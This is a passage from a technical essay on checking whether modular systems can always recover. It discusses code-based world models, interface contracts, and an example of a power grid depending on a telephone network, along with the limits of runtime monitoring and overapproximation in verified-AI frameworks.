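Delgrange presents a research agenda, and acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent and that checking may be too slow for repeated use. He wants each part of a model to have its own measure of reliability, and hopes that agents will assemble verified parts into new behaviours. A checker could in principle test a finished program for recoverability, but it would have to handle the joint states of all the program's parts.

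Working prototypes of modular models already exist for games. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, use a language model to write hundreds of small Python programs, which they call experts. One expert might predict that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing "left" moves the player left. The model multiplies the experts' predictions:

p(next observation) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

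Here pᵢ is the probability that expert i gives to the next observation, and θᵢ is that expert's weight. Experts that predict badly get low weights, and the program removes them. The method built a model of more than 4,000 lines of code for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames. An agent that planned with this model was the only one in the comparison to score any points.

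*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar product of small programs, called laws, to model a survival game with more randomness. Each law has a precondition and an effect, and makes no prediction when its precondition is false. The system learns from a single episode, without rewards or goals. It outperformed a strong baseline in 16 of 23 test scenarios. *CASSANDRA* (2026) also combines code with probabilities, and uses a language model to propose which variables cause which. The paper describes both earlier methods as untested in complex environments with randomness.

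#### Modules that share everything

These models are modular in a different sense from the service protocols and factories. Every expert in PoE-World can read the full history of observations, and every law in Khan and colleagues' model can read the full game state. The experts and laws have no private states, resource budgets or promises to other modules. They are separate so that a learner can add or remove one rule without rewriting the others. Someone still has to examine the assembled model to find out whether the player can always recover.

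Both models also predict each feature of the next state independently, given what has happened so far. This can hide a shared resource. Suppose two jammed pumps are waiting for one impeller, and chance decides which pump gets it. Each pump then works after the next step with probability 0.5. A model that treats the two outcomes as independent gives a probability of 0.25 that both work, but the true probability is zero because there is only one impeller.

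Piriyakulkij and colleagues can exclude such outcomes with hard constraints, which rule out whole scenes as physically impossible. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, adding constraints raised the number of successful plans from 2 to 5 out of 9, and from 2 to 4 in an altered version of the game. One-step prediction accuracy hardly changed. These small samples suggest that one-step accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model predicts long paths correctly, and recovery usually depends on long paths.

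### No rule for recovery yet

None of these proposals appears to include a rule for inferring from its modules' guarantees that a whole system is recoverable. Two recent frameworks combine guarantees about modules, but for other properties.

*ScenicProver* (2025) lets engineers write a contract for each component, support it with a formal proof or probabilistic tests, and combine the results into a case for the whole system. It keeps track of which evidence supports which guarantee. Its contracts use an extension of LTL that can compare values over time, but they seem to describe only single runs. If so, they cannot express that a system can always recover.

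*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) concerns commitments that AI agents cannot break. It builds the agents' environment as a product of modules, and a group of modules can serve as a single module once someone has checked how they fit together. If a payment provider changes its access policy, for example, engineers can trace which contracts depend on the old policy. The robots at the bench got stuck because of shared resources and guarantees between interacting modules, both of which the paper leaves to more general forms of composition.

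### Seven things to disclose

The earlier cases suggest a list of what a module would have to disclose. Each item prevents a failure that the others may miss.

| What the module discloses | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The moves it must offer, as well as those it may make | The planned way back uses a move that the finished component lacks, like the seller that never gives a discount. |
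| The resources it uses, with amounts | Each vehicle can get home, but the depot has fuel for only one. |
| Its goal states, and when it can enter and stay in them | Two machines on one clock are each Open at every other tick, but never at the same tick. |
| Its progress promises, and which other promises each relies on | Two robots each wait for the other to release its tool first. |
| Its gains | Noise fades in each room separately but grows once an intercom connects them. |
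| Its trade-off curves | An engineer combines the best probability for each door, although no policy achieves both. |
| Its error bounds, and the states they cover | A small error grows over repeated attempts, or the way back leads through states where nobody has tested the model. |

Few modules would need all seven. For example, gains matter for continuous feedback, and trade-off curves matter for modules where someone chooses between uncertain outcomes. The list comes from the failures in these cases, so other kinds of system may need more entries.

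A supplier can establish most entries by examining its module alone, but someone still has to compare the entries across modules. Some comparisons are easy, such as adding up amounts of fuel or checking that promises don't form a circle. Others are harder, such as checking whether several modules can be in their goal states at once, which is PSPACE-complete in general.

The entries must also mean the same thing to every module. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are not enough if information loses its meaning between components. For example, one module may call a vehicle "available" when it is parked, and another only when it is also fuelled. Probabilities must also come with the assumptions behind them, such as the range of inputs tested.

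That agenda also suggests that engineers may not need to re-verify a whole system if a new component meets the same contracts and interface obligations as the old one. For recoverability, this depends on what the contracts contain. The two job servers have the same visible runs, so the faulty one would meet a contract about runs and pass as a replacement. It would fail a contract that lists must moves, because it cannot finish the job from the state Lost.

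Some owners will not want to publish these details. A grid operator has good reasons to keep its restart plans secret. Ammann wants certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information, and mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. These might suit entries that only need a comparison. For example, a telephone company could prove that its batteries last longer than the grid operator requires without disclosing how long they last.

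### A power grid and a telephone network

Suppose a region's power grid can fail at any time. To restart it, a control room has to direct crews by telephone for six hours without a break. The telephone network runs on mains power, with backup batteries that last up to four hours. Once they run out, the network stays down until mains power returns. The goal is to have the grid live and the telephone network on mains power.

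Each module passes a separate check. The grid can always restart if the telephones work, and the telephone network can always return to normal if the power comes back. Their interfaces could look like this:

| Entry | Grid module | Telecoms module |
|---|---|---|
| May moves | go dark at any time | go silent when the batteries are empty |
| Must moves | restart, given the resources below | carry calls while it has power; return to mains power when the grid is live |
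| Resources | uses 6 hours of unbroken telephone service for each restart | uses mains power or, without it, batteries that last 4 hours |
| Goal state | live | on mains power, which requires a live grid |
| Progress promises | power within 6 hours of starting a restart, if the telephones work throughout | service as soon as power returns; until then, service for as long as the batteries last |
| Gains and trade-off curves | not needed | not needed |
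| Error bounds | a restart never takes longer than 6 hours | batteries may last up to 20% less than stated |

The goal states are compatible, and both modules offer the moves needed for recovery. The progress promises may be a problem, because the grid's promise relies on the telephones, which eventually rely on the grid. The batteries could break this circular dependency, because they provide some service whatever state the grid is in.

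The resource entries show that restarting the grid needs six hours of telephone service, while the batteries provide at most four. The system therefore cannot recover from the moment the grid goes dark, even though the telephones keep working for hours. If the interfaces stated only that the grid needs telephones and that the telephones have backup batteries, we would miss the problem.

#### Why a bigger battery is not enough

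With an error of 20%, batteries rated for seven hours may last only 5.6 hours. The stated life has to be at least 7.5 hours to guarantee six.

Even then, the system isn't recoverable, because the grid may go dark at any time, including just after a restart. With eight-hour batteries, a restart leaves at most two hours of charge, so a second blackout before the batteries recharge leaves the system stuck. Batteries that last 100 hours would fail the same way after 16 restarts in quick succession, which use 96 hours. Larger batteries make getting stuck less likely, which may be all an operator needs, but no size makes it impossible in this model.

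The system becomes recoverable if the grid module has another must move, such as a manual restart that crews with their own radios can complete in 24 hours without the telephone network. The grid's guarantee then doesn't depend on the telecoms module, and the telephone network's guarantee depends only on the grid's. This one-way dependence is the argument for systems that recover in layers. From any joint state, the crews can restore the power, and the telephone network can then return to mains power while the grid stays live.

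It has to be a must move, because an operator could otherwise save money by not buying the radios and still satisfy the specification.

### Caution that invents a way back

An overapproximation is sound for proving safety but not recovery, because its extra moves may create a recovery path that the real system lacks.

Suppose an engineer doesn't know how old the batteries are and, to be cautious, models them as lasting anywhere from four to eight hours. After a first blackout with full batteries, the model contains a path on which the batteries last eight hours and the crews finish the restart. If the real batteries last four hours, the real system has no such path.

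One solution is to use the rule for modal specifications, which accepts only must moves on the way back. Another is to check each possible battery life as a separate model and require recovery in all of them. The check then fails when the battery life is four hours, as it should. Dalrymple and colleagues already ask for something similar when they require the verifier to check every possible human behaviour. Putting all the possibilities into one model as branches is harmless when checking safety but gives wrong answers about recovery.

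ARIA says its theory projects aim to "soundly over approximate" many application domains. To check recovery, the toolkit would also need underapproximations, which include only moves that the real system certainly has.

Learned models can also contain paths that don't exist in the real environment. Piriyakulkij and colleagues add noise to each expert's predictions so that no value has probability zero. The model therefore gives some probability to every change in an object's movement or visibility, unless a hard constraint forbids it. A test that accepts any step with nonzero probability could find a way back from almost anywhere. WorldCoder, an earlier method in their comparison, produced a model in which the player could fly around the map, and so could escape from any pit.

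Ignoring all improbable steps would remove many of these false paths, but it would also remove rare accidents that can leave the system stuck. An engineer could keep the improbable steps when listing what might go wrong and ignore them when looking for a way to recover.

### Couplings that nobody modelled

Suppose the gates of the grid's substations have electronic locks that check each crew's pass over the telephone network, and the gates appear in neither module. The plan to restart by hand passes every check, but once a long blackout has shut down the telephone network, the crews can't get in. Any proof that combines modules can miss a dependency like this, because it can compare only the entries that someone has written down.

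Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the more general objection that the world may be too complex to model. They point out that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also suggest including the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

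This formula gives little support to recoverability. If ε is 0.001 per hour, the guarantee is 99.4% over a six-hour restart but only 0.016% over a year. Recoverability has no time limit, so the guarantee falls towards zero unless the specification adds a deadline.

A bound on ε is also hard to justify for the states that matter most. Blackouts are rare, so there is little data about how a grid recovers from them. Delgrange describes a similar problem in the warehouse, where an agent trained mainly in one corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, but the model has no data on the forklifts that use it. He wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified. An engineer could apply the same rule to recovery and count only the recovery paths that someone has tested.

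ARIA addresses wrong models by monitoring the system as it runs. Ammann describes this as an additional layer of defence, which checks whether new observations are consistent with the model and reports anomalies that may affect safety. The backup controller can then take over. This should work well for couplings with visible effects in normal operation. For example, if calls fail whenever the grid's voltage dips, a monitor can reveal the connection long before a blackout.

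The locks have no such effect. They open normally every day, and nothing contradicts the model until a crew is standing at a closed gate. By then the system is already stuck, and the backup controller has no path to follow either.

Monitoring is also poorly suited to checking claims about what could happen, because it shows only what the system actually does. If the model includes a way to restart the grid by hand and nobody ever tries it, no observation can prove the model wrong about this.

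Overapproximation further weakens monitoring, because a model that allows more behaviour is consistent with more observations. If a cautious engineer has allowed for unexplained failed calls at any time, the monitor won't flag failed calls during a voltage dip as an anomaly. It is therefore hard to use the same model for both checking recovery and monitoring, and a monitor may need a second, more precise one.

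A backup also needs a safe state to bring the system to. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the backup system has a simpler specification and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. It might only have to stop at the roadside. A power grid can't use shutdown as its safe state, because a blackout is what it has to recover from.

Drills could close part of this gap. If a crew tried to restart one substation by hand with the telephones switched off, it would discover the locks while the rest of the grid was still live. But a drill tests only one path from one state, and fully testing the restart would require deliberately blacking out the whole region.
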